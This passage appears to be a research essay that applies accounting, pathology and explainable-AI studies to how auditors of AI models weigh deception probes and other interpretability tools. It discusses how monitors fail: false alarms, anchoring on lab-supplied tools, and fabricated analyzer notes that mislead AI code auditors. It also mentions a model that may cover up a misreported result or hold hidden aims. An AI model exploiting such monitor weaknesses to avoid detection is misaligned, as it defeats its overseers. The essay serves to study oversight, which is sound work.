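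Real misstatements are rare enough that even a reasonable investigation will usually find nothing. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer cite a study of 160 samples from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement, and in 90% the error was at most 0.5% of the recorded balance. About a quarter of the auditors in their own experiment had never found a serious misstatement. How supervisors treat investigations that find nothing therefore matters a great deal.

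### Marked down for finding nothing

The outcome effect is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Brazel, Jackson and colleagues tested for it in audit supervisors. They kept a staff member's doubts and actions the same and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement. Supervisors gave the staff member lower evaluations when it found nothing, even though the staff member had been right to look. Auditors in the field expected the same from their own superiors.

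Researchers have tried several ways to remove the effect. In the 2016 experiment, staff who consulted their superior before doing the extra work received better evaluations, but consulting did not effectively reduce the influence of the outcome. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer report that supervisors still did not reward justified but fruitless work even when the staff member explained the overrun in the budget file, or when the client's audit committee was likely to shield the team from the costs. Brazel's publication list includes a 2019 paper subtitled "A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation".

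*A Matter of Perspective*, a conference paper, describes a more successful attempt. Its experiment prompted some supervising auditors to take the staff member's perspective before writing the evaluation. These supervisors gave higher ratings than the others did to staff who had justifiably investigated and found nothing. The prompt is easy to add, but it changes only how supervisors rate the work. Staff would have no reason to behave differently until they learned that the ratings had changed.

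A firm could reward justified investigations whatever they find, but rewarding them only occasionally can backfire. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this on 112 senior auditors at an international firm. They gave each auditor a case in which the auditor had already questioned a client's depreciation figures, found no error, annoyed the client and gone over budget. The manager then rated this work either "Exceeded Expectations", which counted as a reward, or "Met Expectations", which did not. Next, the auditors examined sales that had grown by 9% while non-financial measures had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

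Without the reward, 35% of auditors wanted more work when the fall was 1%, and 70% did when it was 41%. With the reward, the share hardly depended on the strength of the warning and was only 44% in the most severe version. The rewarded auditors recognized that the severe figures contradicted the client's account, but they were less willing to investigate or tell their manager. This experiment shows auditors seeing a warning and leaving it alone more clearly than the inherited-chart experiment does. However, the percentages are imprecise because each version had only about 18 auditors, and the rewarded and unrewarded groups did not differ significantly overall.

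The researchers think auditors treated the good rating as a lucky break and then avoided risking it. The rewarded auditors did expect their manager to rate their next task lower than they would rate it themselves. Like the unrewarded auditors, they also expected that investigating the most severe warning would be the most likely to exceed the budget.

Later experiments by the same team suggest auditors learn this reaction at work. According to NC State (2021), the reward backfired again among 36 professional auditors but made 52 accounting graduate students more likely to follow up. In a third experiment, with 71 students, a consistently supportive supervisor increased follow-up, so a firm probably has to reward this kind of work routinely before the rewards help. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 audit supervisors, who gave better evaluations for justified but fruitless work when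 they thought their own superiors would reward them for it.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that supervisors penalize auditors who investigate and find nothing. If staff who find a misstatement get higher ratings than staff who don't, supervisors could be rewarding success, punishing failure, or both. The researchers ran two experiments with practicing auditors to separate the effects of the investigation, its outcome and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize those who found nothing, even for going over budget.

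If Marshall and colleagues are right, auditors have something to gain and little to lose by investigating, and the main obstacle is that many of them believe otherwise. Firms could then do more by showing staff how supervisors rate investigations than by changing the ratings. I find this dispute hard to settle from the evidence so far. Both sides agree that supervisors rate a successful investigation above a failed one, but they disagree about how supervisors would have rated an auditor who never investigated.

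### When the laboratory supplies the tool

An outside model auditor who receives a ready-made deception probe from the company whose model is under audit is like the accountants who inherited Sam's charts, but further from the builder, since Sam was on their team. Li and colleagues leave open whether the effect becomes stronger or weaker when a specialist or a central group builds the test, and they have no data on tests built by the client. My guess is that a model auditor would feel even less ownership of such a probe, but would also have more reason to be suspicious of it.

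An auditor who distrusts a company's own tool should be more suspicious when it finds nothing than when it raises an alarm. The company has an interest in a clean result, so bias in its favor is a more plausible explanation for a clean result than for an alarm. An auditor who trusts all of the tool's output less because the company built it will discount the alarms too, even though the company's interest gives little reason to doubt them.

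The result for the no-chart group also suggests that model auditors using a tool they inherited could do worse than the transcript-only baseline, because the tool replaces some of the reading that would have led them to act. Average uplift would then depend partly on who built the tool, even if its output were identical.

False alarms could be a much bigger problem in this work than in accounting, because some procedures give a tool many chances to be wrong about each transcript. When Anthropic's researchers measured test awareness, they counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentioned being tested. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each description of a clean transcript has a 1% chance of a spurious mention and that these errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is then

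$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

so the procedure would flag about 40% of clean transcripts. If 50 out of 1,000 transcripts contained the real behavior and the tool caught them all, it would also flag about 375 clean ones, and only 12% of its alarms would be genuine. Errors within a transcript probably cluster, which would reduce the number of false alarms, but the example shows how a tool that is right 99% of the time on single tokens can still be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags.

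An auditor who has opened 20 such flags and found nothing may reasonably be slower to investigate the next one. The danger is that they treat an unusually strong flag the same way. Time limits make this worse. An evaluator with six weeks inside a company, as Transluce has at OpenAI, may have little to show for a week spent on a false alarm. If their employer judges the week by its findings, the outcome effect applies to them too. The audited company may also influence who gets the next assignment, unless rules separate the auditor from the company, as they do in financial auditing.

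The accounting experiments suggest some easy things to try. The company could provide a fuller memo than Sam's on how it built the tool, including the example texts, the alarm threshold, and how often the tool is wrong on texts where the answer is known. Auditors could also build a small part of the test themselves, for example by writing some of the example texts or setting the threshold. In the Dutch experiment, building one of five charts and reading about 20 hours of imaginary work were apparently enough to make a difference. Employers could also give credit for well-reasoned investigations that find nothing, provided they do so consistently.

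Model auditors can also measure a tool's false alarm rate before the audit starts, which accountants mostly cannot do. They can run the tool on test models with a planted behavior and on otherwise similar models without one, and count the false alarms. The rate may not carry over exactly to the model under audit, but it would give the auditor a better basis for discounting an alarm than one week of frequent false alarms.

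## When do experts anchor on a machine's answer, and when do they discount it?

Experiments on accountants and doctors give some idea of when experts give a tool's answer too much weight and when they give it too little. None of these experiments included model auditors. Accountants who see a client's figure before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it. They give evidence that contradicts the client less weight when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a human specialist, at least when the explanation is brief. Pathologists, however, gave an AI's number almost as much weight as their own.

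### Seeing the number first

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether auditors weigh uncertain evidence as decision theory recommends or start from an initial figure and adjust it. They asked one group of auditors whether executives commit serious fraud at more than 10 in every 1,000 companies that the largest accounting firms audit, and then asked for an estimate. They asked a second group the same questions with 200 in place of 10. According to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, the first group's estimates were about a third as high as the second group's.

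The two starting numbers differed by a factor of 20 and the estimates by a factor of about three, so the auditors adjusted a lot but not enough. Some may have taken the number as a hint about the true rate, which would make the error more forgivable. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Bazerman describes a classroom version in which the group that starts from 10 gives estimates about half as high as the other group's.

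In a real audit, the obvious anchor is the client's own figure. Auditors often test an account by estimating what it should contain and comparing the estimate with what the client recorded. The test is circular if the recorded figure has already influenced the estimate. Kinney and Uecker (1982) found signs of this influence and pointed out the value of making the estimate without considering the recorded figure. They also presented a procedure for reducing anchoring when auditors generalize from a sample, and a task force used those results in developing the US standard on audit sampling.

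Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, followed the effect through to the auditor's conclusion. They asked 59 senior auditors from a Big 4 firm to estimate a company's gross profit from three years of audited accounts. Thirty-one of the auditors also had the client's unaudited figures for the current year, which overstated gross profit by $1 million, at $20.03 million. The other 28 saw those figures only after making their estimates.

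From then on, both groups had the same information. A manager in the case asked everyone to investigate the rise in profit, and the auditors chose among five explanations. Two were innocent and three were accounting errors, including the true cause. Each explanation came with an audit test result.

| | Saw the client's figure first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
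| First rating of the client's figure (1 = misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Ranked the right test as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Identified the true cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |

The auditors who saw the client's figure first gave estimates that were, on average, about 85% of the way from the other group's estimate to that figure. Part of this shift could be reasonable, because the client's other current-year figures may have been evidence about profit. But that doesn't explain why these auditors were so much worse at finding the cause, even though both groups had the same evidence.

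Pike and colleagues favor the explanation that a target number brings to mind facts that fit it, and that those facts remain easy to recall when the person later weighs possible causes. Consistent with this, the group that saw the figure first rated the innocent explanations as more likely than the errors (6.6 versus 4.7 out of 10), while the other group saw much less difference (5.8 versus 5.2). Even among auditors who ranked the right test first, only two of six in the anchored group named the true cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the other group. These numbers are small, but they suggest that anchoring can affect what auditors conclude from evidence as well as where they look.

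### Does knowing about anchoring help?

A later study, *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker, 2021), also found anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland, using fairly simple tasks. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory that auditors act more conservatively when a client looks riskier by comparison, after controlling for the client's actual risk.

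The Swiss auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them. McGraw Hill's *Professional Judgement Framework*, a textbook chapter adapted from training material by the accounting firm KPMG, calls awareness the most important step in avoiding bias. But auditors who have learned about anchoring may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and experiments on warnings are less encouraging. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a catalog of replications, lists a failed attempt to replicate the finding that warning people in advance affects how far they adjust from anchors they generate themselves. Anchoring itself was robust in a later, larger set of replications. Training in cognitive biases is cheap and may help a little, but an audit firm shouldn't rely on it.

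A second reference point may do more to reduce anchoring. In an experiment reported in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995), auditors estimated the error rate in a population of records from the rate in a sample. Adding the previous year's information appeared to reduce anchoring by making them less confident that the sample's rate was acceptable. The KPMG material similarly recommends considering alternative anchors.

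Experts can anchor on past work as well as on numbers. *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk* describes an experiment with 64 practicing auditors, in which those who knew how the previous year's team had tested for fraud stayed close to its plan.

### When a machine contradicts the client

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give the same advice less weight when it comes from a machine than from a person. Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022) found it in auditors who received evidence against a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when they believed the evidence came from an AI system rather than a human specialist.

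A smaller correction leaves the accounts closer to the client's number, so discounting the machine has the same result here as anchoring on that number. But anchoring alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because they differed only in the source of the evidence.

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a fuller explanation changes how much auditors rely on evidence from a human specialist or an AI system. In the study, 98 audit managers reviewed the money a client had set aside for insurance claims. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the client had set aside $28 million too little, because the firm and the client disagreed about future losses. Some managers read that this evidence came from a human valuation specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's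 AI system. The memo they received either outlined the method and assumptions briefly or discussed them thoroughly. Each manager then proposed a correction, and the researchers treated a larger correction as a sign of greater reliance on the evidence.

With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller corrections when the source was the AI system than when it was the human specialist. With the detailed memo, corrections were larger for the AI system and smaller for the specialist, which made them about equal.

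The researchers explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people who lack the motivation or opportunity to think hard about a message rely on simple cues, such as whether it comes from an expert. A brief memo gives managers little to think about, so they go by whether the source is a person, while a detailed memo lets them judge the assumptions themselves. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research in which auditors skimmed specialists' memos for the conclusion or accepted it at face value, as one would expect if they often rely on such cues.

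If more detail made managers rely less on a human specialist, they had probably been giving the specialist some credit for status alone. The gap in reliance with brief memos could therefore reflect too much trust in people as well as too little in machines. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because nobody knows what the right reserve was. It also doesn't show whether detail would help managers catch a bad analysis. A detailed memo with a poor assumption could still raise reliance on the system if managers found it reassuring and didn't question the assumption.

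### The pull of quantified evidence

Detailed evidence can also draw auditors to its more quantified parts, as Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017) found with auditors testing complex estimates. This differs from anchoring because an auditor can check every figure independently and still spend too little time on the assumptions behind them, which are often where an estimate goes wrong. For example, an insurer may do its arithmetic correctly but start from a forecast of next year's claims that is far too low.

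The client usually supplies much of this evidence and can choose what to quantify. *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* (Amble, 2015) reports that a study by Jennifer Joe and two others found that managers of high-risk companies can influence auditors remarkably easily. *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017) describes a similar finding by Nate Newton and colleagues, that information from management can mislead auditors. Newton's team asked practicing auditors to estimate the cost of a fire at a fictional company, and gave them the company's own estimates and a range of possible costs.

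An interpretability tool similarly gives model auditors some evidence as numbers and leaves some to their judgment. They can chart a deception probe's scores, average them and compare them between models, but they have to judge whether the probe's training examples resemble the kind of deception they are worried about. If model auditors behave like these accountants, they will spend more time on the scores than on the examples, although the examples determine what the scores mean.

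### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Automation bias and anchoring are hard to tell apart because both move a person's answer towards the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while shown an AI's prediction. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

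The researchers measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert answered correctly alone, then switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

Anchoring is a matter of degree, so it needs a different measure. Researchers often use the weight of advice,

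$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model built on the same idea, and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

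They regard this as confirming anchoring bias, but such a weight is not necessarily a mistake. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2},$$

where $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes of the person's and the adviser's errors. When both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. When the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's, it is 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues themselves note that moving halfway towards good independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. So the pathologists may have been using the AI about right, or even too little.

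The 7% is clearer evidence of harm, but all of the experts had the AI's help in the second round, so the experiment doesn't show how often a second look alone would have led them to abandon a correct estimate.

The pathologists relied on the AI more when time was short. The time limit didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. This may not have been anchoring in the usual sense. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier) reports four studies with 898 participants, which did not confirm that having less time pulls people's estimates closer to a more or less random number. The pathologists were looking at useful advice, and relying on it when they had no time to count cells could have been sensible.

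Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI less, as did more experienced experts, but those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An expert's stated confidence after seeing a tool's output is therefore poor evidence that they reached their conclusion independently.

Differences between the tasks may explain why pathologists gave an AI so much weight when audit managers discounted one. The share of tumor cells in an image has a right answer, and nobody was arguing for another one, whereas the insurance reserve depended on a forecast that the client disputed. Commerford and Holman cite a finding that fits this explanation, that consumers resist algorithms for subjective tasks. The measures also differ, since the pathologists had no human adviser for comparison and might have given a colleague even more weight.

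### Assurances and alarms

The direction of a tool's claim can matter as much as its source. Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studied this in AI models auditing code, with no people involved. The models saw pairs of functions from real software, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw fixed. They also received notes in the style of a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it.

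Some of the notes were true and others were fabricated. A false assurance described a safety check that the flawed function didn't have. A false alarm denied that the check in the fixed function was there or that it worked. A careful reader could disprove either one from the code. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, first in four model configurations:

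| Model | Flaws caught: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The false alarms made deepseek-chat more accurate because they led it to look at the operation in question, where it found the check that was supposedly missing. The false assurances gave it no such reason to look, and it missed ten flaws that it had caught with true notes and caught only one that it had missed with them.

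Two of the models caught most flaws whatever the notes claimed, but they also flagged most of the fixed functions. A model that flags nearly everything has little room to respond to an alarm, so Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim. The asymmetry is

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}.$$

For deepseek-chat, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts on flawed functions from 25% to 36%, so the first term is +0.11. False alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on fixed functions from 33% to 21%, so the second term is −0.12 and the asymmetry is 0.23 (assuming that every answer contained a verdict). Liu and Gao then settled on their hypothesis before testing seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

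Showing the model all the true notes raised its accuracy by about two percentage points in the two configurations tested, which could easily be chance. In a small preliminary test on 30 pairs, the model judged 10 correctly without notes but only 5 or 6 with the notes presented as a checklist, because it called more functions safe after working through the items.

Instructions to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help either. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the auditing model which ones had failed, recovered 12 points of the accuracy that one model had lost to false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

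People may not share this pattern. Following up an alarm took the AI models almost no effort, whereas accountants with tight budgets often ignore warnings. Human auditors might also believe alarms too readily. *Analysis of Auditors’ Perceptions and Over‐reliance on Negative Information* (Morris, 1993) found that auditors started from a negative view and relied too heavily on negative information, while students did not. The result for assurances seems more likely to carry over to people, because someone who reads that a check is present has no particular reason to look for it.

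### What to expect from a score or a label

All of the following predictions about interpretability tools are inferences from accountants, pathologists and AI code auditors.

A score is likely to anchor a model auditor most strongly when the auditor sees it before reading the transcript. A feature label could also anchor the auditor, even though it contains no number. In the case of the misreported arithmetic result, an auditor who read the word "deception" first would probably find a cover-up more plausible than one who first read the model's correct calculation. Later evidence might not undo this effect, since few of the anchored accountants identified the true cause even when they had picked out the right test.

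Auditors who make a judgment before opening the tool would avoid anchoring on its answer, but they could anchor on their own. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) notes that a person's own partial calculation can serve as an anchor. Showing auditors how the tool scores ordinary models might help for the same reason that the previous year's figures helped accountants. A deception score of 0.8 is much weaker evidence if harmless models regularly get 0.7.

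Auditors are more likely to dismiss an unfamiliar tool's result when it is a bare score that contradicts someone they consider an expert. Suppose a company's safety team argues that its model has no hidden aims, and a new probe suggests otherwise. An auditor who doesn't know how the probe works will probably stay close to the safety team's conclusion. Details of the probe's method and assumptions should bring the weight the auditor gives the probe closer to the weight given to the safety team, as such details did for audit managers.

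The paragraphs that a natural-language autoencoder writes don't explain how the tool arrived at its description. Experiments in which lay participants see explanations of a model give more direct evidence of how persuasive such text is.

Auditors have two reasons to accept a clean result more readily than an alarm. A clean result usually matches the developer's view, so there is no conflict to resolve, and like the false assurances in the code study, it gives the auditor no specific place to check. An auditor could therefore dismiss a poorly explained alarm and accept an equally poorly explained clean result from the same tool, and both errors would favor the developer. Auditors who are already suspicious of the developer might do the reverse, accepting the alarm and searching hard for faults in the clean result.

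## Do explanations help people notice that a model is faulty?

In most experiments so far, explanations haven't made people better at noticing that a model is wrong. They have often made people more willing to accept its output, whether or not it is right. An explanation here is anything meant to show why a model gave an output, such as highlighted words, a chart of the factors that mattered most, or a paragraph of text.

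Most participants were lay people who did the tasks online, and the models were much simpler than the language models that auditors examine. One study observed data scientists, and another used AI models in place of people.

### People who could see how the model worked

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments in the experiments.

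Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what price the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical US prices. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model at all gave the best estimates, and people who saw the formula did worse than those who saw only the prediction.

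Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a note about the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Participants who could see the formula had also done better in the third experiment, where everyone estimated all the prices before learning about the model. Both results suggest that the problem was attention more than understanding. A model auditor would rarely get such a note, since finding the odd case is a large part of the job.

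### Explanations that should have raised suspicion

If people use explanations to check a model, a nonsensical explanation should make them trust the model less. Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) with 1,058 online participants, who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most saw a model's guess, and some also saw a heat map that supposedly marked the parts of the photograph that influenced its guess.

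The age guesses shown to participants always came from the same fairly good model, but the heat maps were of three kinds. Some were genuine maps from that model, some came from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and some highlighted random spots away from the face. Participants were off by an average of 10.0 years without help and 8.4 years when they saw only the model's guess. When they also saw a heat map, the average error was 8.0 years with the genuine maps, 8.5 with the background maps and 8.7 with the random ones, and these differences were not statistically significant.

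The faulty maps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, even when its guess was poor. Participants rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.71. One participant said the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted its age guesses because they sounded mostly correct.

That participant had a point, since the guesses were decent on the whole. The experiment also doesn't rule out a real effect. According to Chu and colleagues, their data are compatible with random maps moving people's answers up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which would be a sizable loss of trust. The safer conclusion is that obviously bad explanations reduce people's trust less than one would hope, not that they have no effect.

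*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset, a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, and one of two widely used interpretability tools, which chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age.

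Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. On average, the group identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote about the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Some of the accountants had likewise changed their judgment without changing what they intended to do. Few survey respondents in any group mentioned suspicions, and about two-thirds of all respondents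 rated the model as ready.

The study shows that experts can look at a chart of a problem, feel that they understand the chart, and still miss the problem. But everyone in both parts of the study used a tool, so we can't conclude that the tools made data scientists worse at finding problems.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Before 2020, several studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they had learned nothing about when to trust it.

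Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that neither had an advantage. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

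Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that led to its answer scored 88%. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

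For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. If the arguments for wrong answers are about as convincing as those for right answers, reading one makes people more likely to accept the answer without helping them tell whether it is correct. Participants still felt that explanations helped. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

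Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could catch these mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such clear errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

A later experiment tested written explanations on people screening real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that a bare pass-or-reject recommendation from a language model brought their decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a written rationale did not. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the rationale made people even more likely to follow the AI, particularly when it recommended rejection.

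Liu and Gao found roughly the opposite. False assurances misled AI code auditors more than false alarms did. The tasks may explain the difference. Most competition entries lose, so rejecting one is unremarkable, whereas a code auditor who accepts an alarm has to report a flaw.

An explanation can also both help and harm the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 participants classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations were directly associated with fewer switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more of these switches. These indirect effects are less certain because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's views of the AI's competence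 or responsibility.

### A model that failed only Black men

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani tested whether people would notice that a model's overall decision rule was faulty. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

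Trust junk is material in a display that increases trust without telling viewers anything useful about the model. The researchers made three displays with increasing amounts of it and randomly assigned 83 lay participants to one of them:

| Display | What participants saw | Participants | Trust in the model | Rated fairness across race (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest | Who built the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
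| Middle | The same, plus figures on the model's accuracy | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Fullest | The same, plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

All of this information was correct, but the researchers had chosen it to make the model look good. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used grades and test scores, although it used only race and gender. For the similar candidates, participants saw the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, even though the predictions would have made the pattern easier to spot.

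The accuracy figure was misleading too. The model was right about 93.7% of candidates, which sounds impressive until one learns that 94.8% of candidates passed. A rule that passed everyone would therefore have been right more often. The model differs from that rule only in its predictions for Black men. Each Black man who really failed adds a correct prediction, and each one who passed takes one away. If $F$ Black men failed and $P$ passed, out of $N$ candidates, then

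$$\frac{F-P}{N} = 93.7\% - 94.8\% = -1.1\%.$$

$P$ must be larger than $F$, so the model was wrong about most of the people it predicted would fail. If the figures cover all of the roughly 20,000 candidates in the data, about 220 more Black men passed than failed.

Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. Those who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups (p = 0.0025), or about one more candidate in eight. Correll and colleagues also report that participants had wrongly followed the model in 89.3% of errors with the fullest display and 75.3% with the others (p = 0.008).

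In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the sparsest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule, but one person in each group identified part of it, for example by naming race and family income.

Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of these effects are quite uncertain, although the differences in agreement and trust are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. The groups differed significantly on only one of the four fairness questions (p = 0.035), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

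The extra information was also more relevant than the study's framing suggests. The real results of similar candidates are evidence about whether a candidate will pass, though they don't show whether the model is fair. A participant who saw that similar candidates had passed could reasonably agree with the model's prediction of a pass. If the candidate had in fact failed, that participant would have wrongly followed the model. This could explain some of the extra agreement and extra errors. It less easily explains why people trusted the model more or why fewer of them noticed the discrimination.

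A model auditor can run into the same problem with accuracy figures. If 96% of the transcripts in a test set are honest, a deception probe with 95% accuracy does worse than a rule that never flags anything. The auditor can tell only if the display or its documentation gives the share of honest transcripts.

### What an average can hide

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A difference of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation would outperform about 54% of the people who had only the prediction.

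Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, such as those with doubtful randomization or selective reporting, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies at low risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show the most important inputs, those that show similar examples, and those that show what would have changed the prediction.

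Haag's measure was accuracy on the task, so the result doesn't directly answer the question of whether people notice faults. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation makes people 2 percentage points more accurate when it is right but 10 points less accurate when it is wrong. The overall change is

$$0.84 \times 2 - 0.16 \times 10 = 0.08 \text{ percentage points},$$

which no ordinary experiment would detect. An average effect near zero could therefore conceal a serious loss in people's ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which is what an auditor cares about most.

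Fluent text might make this worse. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that language models had written for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, used in place of people. The explanations came from a method that had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier work, but they didn't significantly improve the readers' accuracy on any of the five tasks.

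In one task, Lukassen and colleagues swapped some explanations for ones about a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI judges' average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The differences are small, though, and the increase from the mismatched text was borderline significant (p = 0.051).

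Another task was more like an audit. The researchers corrupted some of the past consumption figures that went into the forecasts, then asked the AI judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts when they saw no explanations but only 15% when they did, apparently because the explanations described the bad inputs as if they made sense.

They also wrongly flagged fewer of the sound forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. So it isn't clear that the explanations made them worse at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory separates this ability from a general readiness to raise an alarm, and measures it as

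$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

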